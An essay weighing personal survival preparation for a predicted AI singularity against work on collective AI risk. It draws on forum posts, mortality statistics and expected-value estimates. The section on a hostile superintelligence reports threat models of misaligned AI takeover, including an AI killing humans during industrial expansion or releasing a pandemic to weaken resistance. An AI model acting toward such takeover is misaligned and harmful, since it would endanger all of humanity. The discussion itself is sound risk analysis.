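# Personal survival preparation before a predicted singularity: prosocial act or distraction from collective risk

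## What the dispute is about

Some people expect artificial intelligence to transform the world within years, and they take steps to stay alive until then and through the upheaval. They drive less, store food and water, look for a house outside the city, or save more money. They are waiting for the singularity, a predicted period in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the world faster than people can foresee. The mathematician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism in 1965. A machine that could improve its own design would produce a better machine, which would improve the design again, and so on, faster each time. Forecasters now tend to distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do, from superintelligence, a later stage that would be far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

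Personal preparation is anything a person does mainly to raise the chance that they and their household survive until and through the singularity. Critics object that the gravest dangers of advanced AI are collective risks, which fall on everyone together and no one can remove alone. They argue that stockpiling food does not protect against such risks, and that the time spent on it could have gone to collective prevention, meaning work that lowers the danger for everyone, such as safety research, regulation and campaigning. Defenders answer that prepared people burden others less in a crisis and can help them.

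### An exchange on LessWrong

Much of the argument appears in one post and three comments. On 28 March 2025 Matt Brooks posted the *Singularity Survival Guide* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. The same text also appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Brooks thought the singularity could come within 5 to 20 years and that daily life afterwards might "become paradise". Brooks therefore wrote that staying alive until then "should be a top priority for yourself and those you care about".

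Most of the advice is about avoiding ordinary causes of death. Brooks looked for the likeliest preventable causes of death or injury in the near term, and the cheapest effective remedies, and came up with six headings, none of them related to AI. The first is road accidents, where the advice is to drive less, buy a car with a top safety rating and keep the phone out of reach. For drug overdose, which Brooks says involves fentanyl contamination in 68% of cases, the remedies include testing substances and keeping naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. To prevent suicide, Brooks advises restricting access to lethal means and treating mental illness early, and to avoid violence, leaving a relationship at the first physical abuse. For infections, the advice is vaccines, air filters and masks, and for heart disease and stroke it is exercise, a healthy diet, blood pressure control and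 not smoking. A shorter list at the end deals with unrest during the transition. Brooks recommends following reliable news, planning how to leave a dense city, keeping at least two weeks of food and water, having several sources of income, and building social networks for mutual help.

A reader downvoted the post on the grounds that, if the singularity is near, the largest risks are "communal, not individual", and "it is not prosocial to maximize personal flourishing under these circumstances". "Prosocial" can describe an action that benefits other people or one intended to benefit them. The reader did not say which sense applied, and the rest of the exchange depends partly on the difference.

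Brooks replied that the guide's suggestions were easy, quick and cheap to follow, and that none of them promoted individual flourishing at the community's expense. If society was heading into a difficult period, Brooks wanted more reasonable, prepared and thoughtful people to help guide humanity through it. Brooks also thought the downvote was harsh, because it meant fewer people would learn what was most likely to kill them.

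The reader conceded at once, saying they had misread the post, partly because of the "top priority" sentence. They said the steps were wise and deserved encouragement, and that they would have upvoted the post if Brooks had framed it like the comment.

The reader quoted the sentence they objected to only as far as "yourself", leaving out "and those you care about". The omitted words soften it a little, though they still cover only a person's own circle. The phrase "a top priority", rather than "the top priority", also leaves room for other priorities. But the reader's objection was not unreasonable. The original post contains no advice to help strangers, and Brooks suggests only in the reply that prepared people would help steer humanity through a crisis, expressing this as a hope and giving no evidence.

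It is hard to tell what changed the reader's mind. Brooks's reply kept all the advice from the post but used a prosocial framing, describing what the steps might do for other people. It also added new claims, chiefly that the steps cost very little. The reader may have responded to the framing, the new claims or simply a civil answer, and one conversation cannot separate these as experiments on wording can. The LessWrong post received only four comments and a score of 6, so it does not show how many people hold either view.

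The claim that the advice is easy, quick and cheap to follow is only partly right. It holds for putting a phone out of reach, but not for developing "multiple income streams" or, for most people, losing weight. Brooks did try to keep demanding items out. In a second discussion, under the *Singularity Survival Guide* on the effective altruism forum, a commenter argued that loneliness was the greatest risk for most people and cited the US Surgeon General's comparison of it with smoking. Brooks asked how much loneliness adds to a person's chance of dying in the next ten years, wondered whether it was even a thousandth of the effect of cars, and pointed out that curing it might take hundreds of hours. The guide was for risks that were short-term, serious and tractable. If Brooks had applied that test strictly throughout, following the guide would take fairly little time, and the reader's objection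 would have been weaker.

### Why the same belief points both ways

People who expect the singularity have an unusual reason to look after themselves. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay about the fears and hopes of the LessWrong community, traces the forum's motivation to the "age-old quest to defeat death" rather than to flying cars or nuclear power. On this view, superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases, so someone who dies in a car crash two years before it arrives loses far more than the usual few decades of life.

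Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safer habits lower a person's chance of dying in the next ten years by one in a thousand. If forty more years of life would follow, the habits add about two weeks of life on average (a thousandth of forty years). If a thousand years would follow, they add a year. All the extra value comes from the prediction, so a person who doubts it should count only the two weeks, which may still be worth the effort of moving a phone.

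The value of personal preparation also depends on the shared danger, because the long life follows only if the singularity goes well. Many of the people who hope for that life also fear misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the worst disaster considered in *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* (2026), a post on the effective altruism forum, misaligned AI kills everyone on Earth, and even the most luxurious bunker would not help. If the chance of a good outcome is one in two, the year of expected life from safer habits falls to about six months, and driving more carefully cannot make up the difference. Changing the odds of a good outcome, however, would change the prospects of everyone alive. So a believer can read the same forecast both as a reason to wear a seat belt and as a reason to drop everything and work on AI safety.

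By December 2026, forecasts of upheaval within a few years were common among people close to the technology, though far from unanimous. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* takes their word that two to four years is a real possibility. John-Clark Levin, who wrote *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* after years of research on the route to superhuman AI, thinks AGI is likely within a decade. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher known for a book on threats to humanity's survival, told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably".

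### What people do to prepare

It helps to sort personal preparation into four kinds, because they differ a good deal in cost and in the predictions they depend on.

Most of Brooks's guide is about avoiding ordinary causes of death, and the clearest example is driving less. This kind of preparation is meant to keep a person alive until the singularity, and it is useful even if the singularity never comes. The other kinds are more about getting through the upheaval.

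Household supplies are the most conventional of these. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios*, another LessWrong post, starts from the standard advice for earthquakes, such as packing an overnight bag and storing extra water, and asks whether households can prepare similarly for disasters caused by AI. Brooks's two weeks of food and water are an example, and some governments urge their citizens to keep similar supplies for reasons unrelated to AI. Supplies are useful in a survivable disruption, meaning a disaster, such as a long outage or an epidemic, that kills or harms some people and in which supplies or shelter change who survives.

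Shelter and relocation plans range from a reinforced room, to Brooks's plan for getting out of a dense city, to a second home in the country or a private bunker. Both the cost and the dependence on a particular forecast rise steeply along that range. A bunker, for example, would be of little use if the disaster turned out to be mass unemployment.

Benjamin Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) is mainly about money. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends building up large savings because wages could collapse once machines do the work. Long-term, fixed-rate debt may also pay off in an AI-driven boom, in Todd's view, because the repayments stay the same while the returns on whatever the borrower bought may rise. Todd also suggests getting citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States or a close ally,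 because its government may share some of that wealth with its citizens. The advice includes carrying out plans that could expire, such as a career move or emigration, before an intelligence explosion. Todd chose steps that would be worth taking even if AGI is a long way off. Much of this advice also came up in Todd's interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, *How to Prepare for AGI* (2025), which also covered land as a scarce asset and the choice of skills either close to AI or far from it.

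Savings guard against poverty more than against death, so they count as survival preparation only in a loose sense. They matter here because the people who write these guides list them alongside water and masks, and critics object to all of them on the same grounds. Todd and Brooks also both recommend a supportive community, which does not fit any one of the four kinds because nearby friends help both in an outage and after a job loss.

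The reader's complaint about "personal flourishing" sounds strange when applied to a seat belt. It is a stronger objection to someone who buys a farm because they expect the city to fail, or who gets a second passport to be in the right country when the money arrives.

### Three questions inside the word "selfish"

The usual word for the charge is "selfish", though neither Brooks nor the reader used it. People who do may be asking any of three questions.

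One question is whether preparation harms other people. The answer depends on spillovers, the good or bad effects of one person's preparation on people who had no part in it. A driver who puts the phone away makes the road safer for pedestrians too. A shopper who clears the shelf of masks during an epidemic leaves the neighbours without any. The person's motives don't change these effects. Of the questions in dispute, Brooks answered this one most directly, by denying that any of the suggestions would hurt the community.

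The reader's first comment makes most sense as a complaint that personal preparation, even if harmless, is a poor use of effort when a much better use was available. The complaint depends on the unstated premise that time spent on one's own safety comes out of time for collective prevention. That is true of an AI safety researcher who gives up a working week to fit out a cellar, but not of somebody who would otherwise have watched television. The loss could also be indirect. People who feel privately protected may stop supporting measures that would protect everyone, an effect known as crowding out. The risk seems greatest where they believe they have a private exit, a means of escaping a shared danger without removing it. Brooks's remark that the steps require few resources addresses only the direct loss of time.

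Whether the person is to blame is a separate question. Most people spend most of their waking hours on themselves and their families, and few of us reproach them for it. Under a strictly impartial standard, which counts everyone's life equally, storing water for oneself might be wrong, but so would taking holidays and eating in restaurants. Anyone who blames the prepper in particular has to explain how storing water is different.

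Blame also depends on what else a person does. The announcement *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) names Brooks as lead developer of a platform that helps donors find and fund work against existential risk from AI, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future. Anyone who judged Brooks by the "top priority" sentence alone would have been badly wrong. This case shows that a person can both prepare for their own survival and work to reduce the collective risk, but one case doesn't show that preparation leads people towards such work, or even that the two often go together.

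By the end of the exchange, Brooks and the reader agreed about the advice. The reader never withdrew the claim that the largest risks are communal, and Brooks never disputed it. How much that claim counts against personal preparation depends on what kinds of disaster AI could cause, and in how many of them some people would survive only because of their supplies or shelter.

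## Which AI disasters personal preparation could help with

Supplies and shelters can change who lives only in a survivable disruption, a point on which Ben Norman bases *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*. They can't help if everyone dies, and they aren't needed if life carries on much as before. Norman calls the scenarios in between the "messy middle". Examples include an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that does great damage online before people contain it, large riots, and severe conflict between states.

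### Putting numbers on the middle

Suppose the future holds one of three things: a good outcome, a survivable disruption, or the death of everyone. Stored food does not alter anyone's chance of dying in the first or the last, so its whole benefit is

probability of a survivable disruption × (chance of dying in it unprepared − chance of dying in it prepared).

If there is a 25% chance of disruption, and preparation lowers the chance of dying in it by 1 percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, then preparation saves about one in 400 of the people who prepare. Both inputs are invented, and the benefit is proportional to each. If the chance of disruption is only 5%, preparation saves one person in 2,000. If the chance is 25% but preparation lowers the risk of death by 5 points, it saves one in 80.

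Preparation cannot save more people than the disaster would have killed. If a disruption kills one person in 500, even perfect preparation lowers the risk of death by only 0.2 percentage points, and at a 25% chance of disruption the benefit is 0.05 points. Supplies don't protect against extinction, so the benefit shrinks if extinction is more likely and disruption less likely. Extinction could also follow a disruption. If half of the people whom supplies save would die in a later AI takeover anyway, a benefit of 0.25 points falls to 0.125.

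In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, thought most scenarios with extremely capable AI would be either very good or very bad. If we all end up rich or dead, it hardly matters who saved or invested with more foresight. Kaufman thought personal decisions would matter most if AI turned out to be no more transformative than the internet, and so kept saving for retirement and booking dance gigs a year or more ahead, despite expecting serious changes to society within two to five years.

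This reasoning works better for money than for survival, because a person has to be alive to enjoy a very good outcome. The middle-band argument applies to the water, masks and bunker, but not to the safer driving and vaccines in Brooks's guide, which matter most if all goes well.

By September 2026, Kaufman increasingly expected a middle period in which things "get weird for a while", whether the end is good or bad, and worried about fragile supply chains and the release of an engineered pathogen (*Personal Effort to Reduce Biorisk*, 2026). This view implies a higher probability of disruption in the formula, but neither Kaufman nor Norman put a figure on it.

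The formula applies to each kind of disaster separately, and the results can be added as long as the disasters don't overlap much. A single figure would hide how much the benefit of preparation differs between them. Suppose a long outage has a 15% chance and supplies cut the risk of dying in it by 0.05 percentage points, while a severe epidemic has a 5% chance and a good mask cuts the risk by 3 points. Preparing for the outage then reduces the overall risk of death by 0.0075 points and preparing for the epidemic reduces it by 0.15, twenty times as much, even though the outage is three times as likely.

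### A cyberattack on payments and power

Norman recommends keeping enough food, water, medicine and batteries to last one or two weeks if basic services fail. People with space and money might keep one or two months' worth, but Norman is less sure the extra is worthwhile.

Illinois Extension's *Emergency food supply*, a guide from a university's public advice service, allows one gallon of water per person per day, so a family of four needs 56 gallons (about 210 litres) for two weeks. Food takes up less room but spoils. The University of Georgia lists a shelf life of two years for dry pasta, one year for white flour, up to nine months for vegetable oil and six months for brown rice. Someone who expects trouble at an unknown date within the decade therefore has to keep eating and replacing the stock.

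Preparation probably reduces a healthy adult's chance of death only slightly, since most people would survive two weeks without power anyway, if uncomfortably. The reduction is larger for someone who depends on daily medication and has a reserve of it. A person on dialysis needs a working clinic, which stored water cannot replace. If payment systems fail while the power stays on, shops will still have food, but people will have trouble paying for it. Cash would help in that case, though Norman does not mention it.

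Norman also wants households to use unique passwords, two-factor authentication and backups, and to agree to check urgent requests for money through another channel before sending any. These are sensible steps against AI-assisted fraud, but they protect savings more than lives and do nothing to keep the grid running.

An outage of several months would be much deadlier, and two weeks' supplies would only delay the danger unless help arrived. How much help a household could expect depends on where it lives. In a 2025 report for the UK's National Preparedness Commission, Professor Tim Lang concluded that Britain lacks a coherent strategy for food security. He told BBC Science Focus' *Most doomsday preppers have it wrong* that Switzerland stores three months of major commodities. Private supplies are therefore more useful in Britain, which has no such public store.

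### An engineered epidemic

Preparation makes more sense against disease, because a severe epidemic could kill a large share of the people it infects and a cheap device can prevent infection. The danger may also be growing. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects near-term AI advances to help attackers more than defenders and gives this as a reason for urgency.

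The device is a reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters. Norman, following Kaufman's advice, suggests a model that costs roughly £20 to £40 and recommends buying it early because supplies could run out quickly in a severe pandemic. It has to fit, so other members of the household may need different sizes, and a beard can break the seal.

Engineers rate such masks by protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles they would without a mask. *The four pillars*, a plan for defending society against the worst biological attacks, adds that some masks also filter outgoing breath. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear such masks with a factor of 100, the healthy one receives a ten-thousandth of the usual dose, which might stop even a pathogen near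 the theoretical limit of transmissibility. Someone who buys a mask alone gets only a hundredfold reduction, because the rest depends on what other people are wearing. Everyone also loses their mask's protection when they take it off to eat.

Cleaning the air at home offers protection for some of those hours. Kaufman would buy a $165 air purifier, perhaps $500 of germ-killing far-ultraviolet lamps, and a $70 particle counter to check how well the purifier works in a particular room. For extreme cases, Wiblin and Snyder-Beattie (2025), in a summary of their interview for 80,000 Hours, describe using a furnace fan or leaf blower to push air through filters made from materials such as household insulation. This raises the pressure indoors, which keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. Such measures are meant to protect people until more expensive countermeasures are ready. Bakerlee still lists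 rigorously tested instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room as a project that somebody should take up, so for now the purifier is the safer choice.

A household that can stay at home has less need of any of this. Kaufman puts the cost of a pantry with three months of food at about $9 per person per year. The figure is low because the household eventually eats the food, so Kaufman counts only the lost return on the money tied up in it. The figure leaves out storage space and the work of rotating the stock, and Kaufman limits the advice to people who have some space and like to cook.

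All of these defences depend on people knowing that an epidemic has begun. In *Last line of defense*, Ulrik Horn borrows the biologist Kevin Esvelt's distinction between "wildfire" pandemics, which spread fast and visibly, and "stealth" pandemics, which spread before anyone has symptoms. Protective equipment is the main defence against a wildfire pandemic. A stealth pandemic calls for early detection, because people can catch the disease before they know to put on a respirator. Kaufman works on early detection professionally, but no household could do it.

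### Biological shelters and what they cost

Horn designs shelters for a different threat, mirror bacteria. Scientists might one day build these organisms from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Natural predators and immune systems might fail to control them, so they could multiply in soil, water and air for years. Horn worries mainly about terrorists and laboratory leaks. AI would increase the danger if it made such organisms easier to create.

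The shelter is a plastic bubble that stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse. Fans force air into it through several high-grade filters in a row, and the raised pressure keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. The surrounding building blocks the wind, since a strong gust could overcome that pressure.

Horn worked out how much filtering this requires. Four people need at most about 80 cubic metres of fresh air a day. Horn doubles this to 160 for safety, which comes to somewhat under 100,000 cubic metres a year. The highest microbe concentrations Horn found on record, from dust storms, are around ten million per cubic metre, so about a trillion (10¹²) microbes would reach the filters over a year. Horn assumes that a single one could kill everyone inside and wants the chance of that to be no more than 1%, so the filters may let through only one microbe in 10¹⁴.

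The evidence falls a little short of this. During the Cold War, Los Alamos tested filters in series for plants that handled plutonium dust. They let through one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ in the worst case. Under Horn's assumptions, the average result would mean about one microbe getting in a year, and the worst about a hundred. Horn is fairly certain that filters can reach one in 10¹⁴ or better. The assumptions are also harsh, since they amount to a year-long dust storm.

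Horn's headline cost is under $10,000 per person, and it comes from this list:

| Item | Horn's estimate |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Inflatable shell | $10,300 |
| Sterile water supply, without a well | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Off-grid power in a sunny place | $12,000 |
| Food for six people for one year | $7,200 |
| One protective suit for going outside | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide vapour generator for decontamination | $5,000 |
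| Total | $46,400 |

Split among six people, the total is $7,733 each. But that covers only materials and assumes a plainer, roomier shell than the first commercial version, which Horn expected to sell for $39,000 with space for up to four people. If four people bought that version and added the power, the year's food, the suit and the vapour generator at the listed prices, they would pay about $62,800, or $15,700 each. Two more years of food would raise each person's share to about $18,100.

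Even then they could hardly go out. The best suits Horn found cut exposure by a factor of somewhat more than 50,000, but an hour outside in the assumed conditions would require a factor of ten million. The occupants would also have to remove up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back, and put up with one another for months or years. A commenter on Horn's post argued that some existing antibiotics would still work on mirror bacteria, and that the greater danger was damage to the biosphere and the food supply, which a shelter would not prevent.

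Horn acknowledges that the shelters are meant to keep people alive until efforts elsewhere make it possible to live outside again. Their value to a family therefore depends on a collective response that the family cannot provide. Horn also thinks most effort, at least for now, should go into preventing a mirror-life catastrophe.

Horn says that shelters do not protect effectively against wildfire and stealth pandemics, and that each threat needs a separate solution. Kaufman, who sits on the board of Horn's company, likewise recommends masks and purifiers for ordinary households.

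### War and unrest

Supplies stored for an outage would also let a household stay off the streets for a week or two during a riot. War is harder to plan for because so much depends on location. A house far from cities and military bases would help greatly in a nuclear exchange, provided its owners already lived there or left before the roads filled up. They would have to act on a forecast, and they would live with the drawbacks even if the war never came. People in the country usually live further from a hospital and drive more, and road accidents are the first danger on Brooks's list.

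Bunkers are sold as protection that doesn't require moving. Ron Hubbard, whose company Atlas Survival Shelters makes them, told Fortune (2024) that they are good for anything from a tornado to nuclear fallout or a pandemic. His prices start at $20,000 and average $500,000. An ordinary building provides much of the same protection against fallout at no cost. Officials usually advise people to get into a basement or the middle of a large building and stay there for at least a day, because the radiation fades quickly. A bunker adds the most protection for people close to a blast or under repeated bombardment. According to The Independent, some of Hubbard's models have sealed air systems that supply filtered air for 30 days. That is ample for fallout but a small fraction of the year that Horn designs for. If a large war ruined harvests, survivors would need food for years.

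### A hostile superintelligence

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the effective altruism forum, agrees with Norman that no bunker would help against an AI that kills everyone, and gives two reasons that apply to any shelter. People in a bunker are waiting for a disaster to pass, but after an AI takeover there may be no habitable world to return to. They also depend on stored supplies, spare parts and other people's skills, which run out or disappear once the outside economy is gone.

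A few people think some humans could survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half the people alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. He expects that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing them would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for humans might be enough. One reader accepted this reasoning but thought there was at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even that much.

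The claim that a rational AI would remove every human because even one survivor poses some risk seems too strong. Hunting down the last few people would take effort and resources, and an AI with complete control might have little to fear from them.

Even if half of humanity survived, however, the survivors would not necessarily be the people who had prepared. In Greenblatt's account, whether people live or die depends mostly on what the AI wants, which stored food would not change. Preparation could help against killing during the takeover itself. An AI might release a pandemic to weaken resistance, or a failed takeover attempt might kill many people before a later one succeeds. A respirator could save someone in either case, though their fate afterwards would still depend on the AI.

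In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that such partial disasters are likely. Levin argues that if people saw billions dying, they would fight back and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths soar. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while only a small minority kill around half of those on board. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny captive remnant, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

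Under those figures, preparation has little benefit. If an AI takeover has a 20% chance, a fifth of takeovers kill many people without killing nearly everyone, and preparation cuts the risk of death in those by one percentage point, the benefit is 0.04 points, less than a sixth of the 0.25 points in the first example. The one-point cut is also generous, because the attacker may be looking for survivors.

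*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* gives the most detailed advice for this case, sorting takeovers by whom the AI wants to kill. If the AI is not hostile and only wants atoms, the advice is to get far away, ideally to Mars, or to buy a good boat, because the ocean is likely to be a low-priority source of material. If it targets its opponents, the advice is to be harmless, and if it targets a nation, to move to a neutral country. If it sees all humans as a threat, the expectation is that it will stop doing so within seconds of securing control, and the advice is to welcome it and adapt.

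A commenter objected that humans kill many harmless ants, and that survivors would have to be valuable to the AI or more trouble to kill than to keep alive. A boat would not help if the oceans boiled, which Greenblatt mentions as a by-product of industrial expansion. A household would also have to choose among these plans before it knew the AI's goals. Moving to a neutral country is the most practical plan, but it would work mainly against a human government using AI as a weapon, which is closer to an ordinary war than to an AI takeover.

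## Weighing a week spent on oneself against a week spent on the shared danger

Stored food and a good mask could save some lives in a survivable disruption, but choosing, buying and maintaining them takes time and money that could go to prevention. This is the most reasonable argument that personal preparation is a distraction, and critics can make it without accusing anyone of bad motives. To support it, they must estimate what a week of each kind of work achieves and decide whose lives to count.

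### The risk of dying before the singularity

For disasters that have never happened, any estimate of the benefit is partly guesswork. The benefit of safer habits is easier to estimate because governments count deaths from ordinary causes.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* uses the example of motorcycling to argue for staying alive. Someone who takes up riding at 35 risks losing about 45 years of life, or several times as many if AGI greatly extends lifespans. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* roughly supports the 45-year figure, putting remaining life expectancy at 35 at 43 years for American men and 47 for women. Levin therefore advises against motorcycles, hard drugs, binge drinking, driving while drunk or tired, and dating violent people. Slower dangers matter less on this view. Smoking, for example, will probably kill fewer of today's young people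 than current statistics suggest, though Levin still advises against it.

Levin also writes that accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. That is correct for 2023, when the three causes killed 119,430 people of those ages (CDC, *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States*) out of 206,496 who died from all causes (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2025, *Mortality in the United States*). In 2024 the share dropped to 54%, mainly because accidental deaths fell by about a fifth (CDC, *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*). The share also declines steeply with age, from 62% among people aged 25 to 34 to 43% among those aged 35 to 44, as heart disease and cancer become more common. For someone of 35, on the border between those groups, about half is a fair guess.

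Young adults' risk of dying is already small, so even halving it gains them little. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional 2025 death rates of 111 per 100,000 at ages 25 to 34 and 204 per 100,000 at 35 to 44. In the Social Security Administration table, about 1.4% of men and 0.7% of women who reach 35 die before 40. Both percentages are now a little high, because the table uses 2023 death rates, which have since fallen. Even if safer habits removed all of this risk, they would raise an average 35-year-old's chance of reaching 40 by no more than these amounts.

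Most people can remove much less risk. Of the 29,138 accidental deaths at ages 35 to 44, the CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024* attributes 19,607 to poisoning, mostly drug overdoses, and 6,364 to traffic. People who don't use drugs have already avoided most of the poisoning risk. The traffic deaths come to about 14 per 100,000 people a year. Someone at average risk who halved their traffic risk for five years would raise their chance of surviving those years by 0.035 percentage points, or about one in 3,000. Someone who uses street opioids could gain far more from treatment, or from keeping naloxone within a friend's reach.

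### One life against eight billion

Let g be the amount by which a week of precautions raises a person's chance of survival. A generous value is 0.005, or half a percentage point. For someone aged 35 to 44, eliminating all risk of death from accident, suicide and homicide for five years would raise the chance of survival by slightly less than that, so 0.005 makes sense only if the week also provides some protection against disasters.

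Let d be the amount by which a week of collective prevention lowers everyone's chance of dying. On average the precautions save g lives and the prevention saves N × d, where N is the world's population. An impartial person should therefore choose prevention when

N × d > g.

With g = 0.005 and N = 8.2 billion, d has to exceed about 6 in 10 trillion.

A purely self-interested person gains g from the precautions but only d from prevention, because they are just one of the people it protects. They should choose prevention only if a week of it would lower the whole world's risk by more than half a percentage point, and hardly anyone has that much influence. A selfish individual with an ordinary job would therefore do better to buy a respirator. People who expect the singularity sometimes say that the best way to survive it is to make sure it goes well, which is good advice for humanity but not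 for this individual.

Few people are entirely impartial or entirely selfish. If a person gives each stranger's life a weight w compared with their own, prevention is the better use of the week when d × (1 + w × N) is greater than g. The table shows how large d has to be, depending on whom the person counts, for the generous value of g and for one a tenth as large.

| Whose lives count | Minimum d if g = 0.005 | Minimum d if g = 0.0005 |
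|---|---|---|
| Only one's own | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One's own and those of 99 friends and relatives, equally | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| One's own in full, and every stranger's at a millionth | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 16 million |
| Everyone's equally | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 1 in 16 trillion |

Even someone who cares a million times more about themselves than about a stranger can justify working on prevention with 8,000 times less influence than an egoist would need. The calculation doesn't settle how much partiality is defensible, which is a moral question.

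So Brooks's critic, who said that the largest risks are communal, also needs a view about leverage, meaning how much one person's effort changes the shared risk, as well as a view about whom to count. A danger can be enormous and threaten everyone equally while one person's week does nothing to reduce it. In that case d is zero, and even a perfectly altruistic person should store water.

The formula also assumes that the whole week would otherwise go to prevention. If only 1% of it would have, the loss is 1% of N × d, and the required d rises a hundredfold to about 6 in 100 billion. (This ignores any effect that feeling safe might have on a person's support for collective measures.)

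Self-interest can favor work on the shared danger when people can make binding agreements. Suppose a million people agreed to give a week each. Each would lose g, the personal benefit of their own week, but gain d from every week given, for a total of a million times d if returns did not diminish. A selfish voter could therefore sensibly support a tax to pay for AI safety while refusing to volunteer for it.

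The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules. By that measure, the economist Charles Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum summary of Jones's paper, reports a recommendation that the United States spend 1 to 8% of its GDP each year on reducing the risk. The summary adds that these figures do not depend on concern for future generations.

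### How much a week of prevention achieves

Nobody has measured d. People usually estimate it by guessing what the whole field of AI safety will achieve and dividing by the number of people in it.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, does this with a low case and a median one. In the low case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years lower the chance of extinction by an expected one in 10,000, or about 1 in 100 billion for each researcher's week. In the median case, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points, or about 4 in 100 million per week. The two results differ by a factor of 4,000, but even the low one is about 16 times what an impartial person needs when g is 0.005. Both are averages, and an extra researcher probably achieves less because others will already have taken many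 of the best projects.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) is a more detailed attempt, written by a first-year university student who was choosing a career. It assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, that each doubling of research effort cuts that risk by 5% in relative terms, and that 30% of the work would not have been done by anyone else. It estimates that 3.6 years of work by a new graduate would do as much good as giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for about $4,000, which is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives. The calculation counts 90 billion people, including future generations, so the implied reduction in risk is about 4 in 100 million over the 3.6 years, or 2 in 10 billion per week.

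The post attributed the 0.75% to a forecasting group, but a member of that group later pointed out that it had estimated 25%, which would make d about 30 times larger. The student had taken the 5% from a suggestion in a forum comment and chosen the 30% by judgment. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. It is still useful for that, since the inputs would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300 in the pessimistic direction before an impartial researcher should switch to precautions.

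Safety work may also make matters worse. One commenter on the student's post believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Another thought that even a nonsensical project does damage, because it draws attention away from better ones. A third cited a model whose default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. On those settings, the project has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of harming. If the possible benefits and harms are equally large, the expected gain is only 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. If the harms are sufficiently larger, d is negative, and an impartial person would do better to store water or do anything else harmless.

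All of these estimates are for professionals. For everyone else, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* recommends changing jobs because, it argues, a career is a person's best opportunity to reduce the risk. The field needs people in policy and operations as well as technical research, and the charity also has a guide to getting into AI safety in three months. Somebody with a week could start following it, though most of the benefit would depend on what they did in later years. They could also help a campaign for regulation or write to their representatives.

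The value of a week's campaigning is especially hard to estimate, because the week almost always changes nothing but very rarely changes a decision. Suppose it has a one in 10 million chance of getting a law passed, and the law would lower everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Then d is 1 in 10 billion, well above the impartial threshold. If the chance is instead one in 10 billion, d is 1 in 10 trillion, which is below it. I know of no evidence that would let a campaigner tell which case applies.

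Donations can be judged against a benchmark outside AI. At $4,000 per life saved, a $400 gift saves 0.1 lives on average. That is 20 times the benefit of precautions with a g of 0.005, or five times if the precautions protect all four members of a household equally well. An impartial person with $400 should therefore donate it even if they think AI safety research is worthless, though the same comparison also rules out most other household spending.

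### How much preparation is enough

Impartial people should still take some precautions, particularly if they work on prevention, because their death would end that work. Suppose a safety researcher expects to work for five more years, or about 10,000 hours. A death during that time would on average come halfway through, so 5,000 hours would be lost. Each 0.1 percentage point added to the researcher's chance of surviving the five years therefore saves an average of about five hours of work.

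This gives a rough test for individual steps. In the earlier example of a severe epidemic, a mask reduced the overall risk of death by 0.15 points, which would be worth seven and a half hours to this researcher, while ordering one and checking the fit might take an hour. Halving the average road risk is worth a little under two hours. Skipping unnecessary trips passes easily because it saves time, but replacing the car with a slower bus could fail unless the researcher can work on the way.

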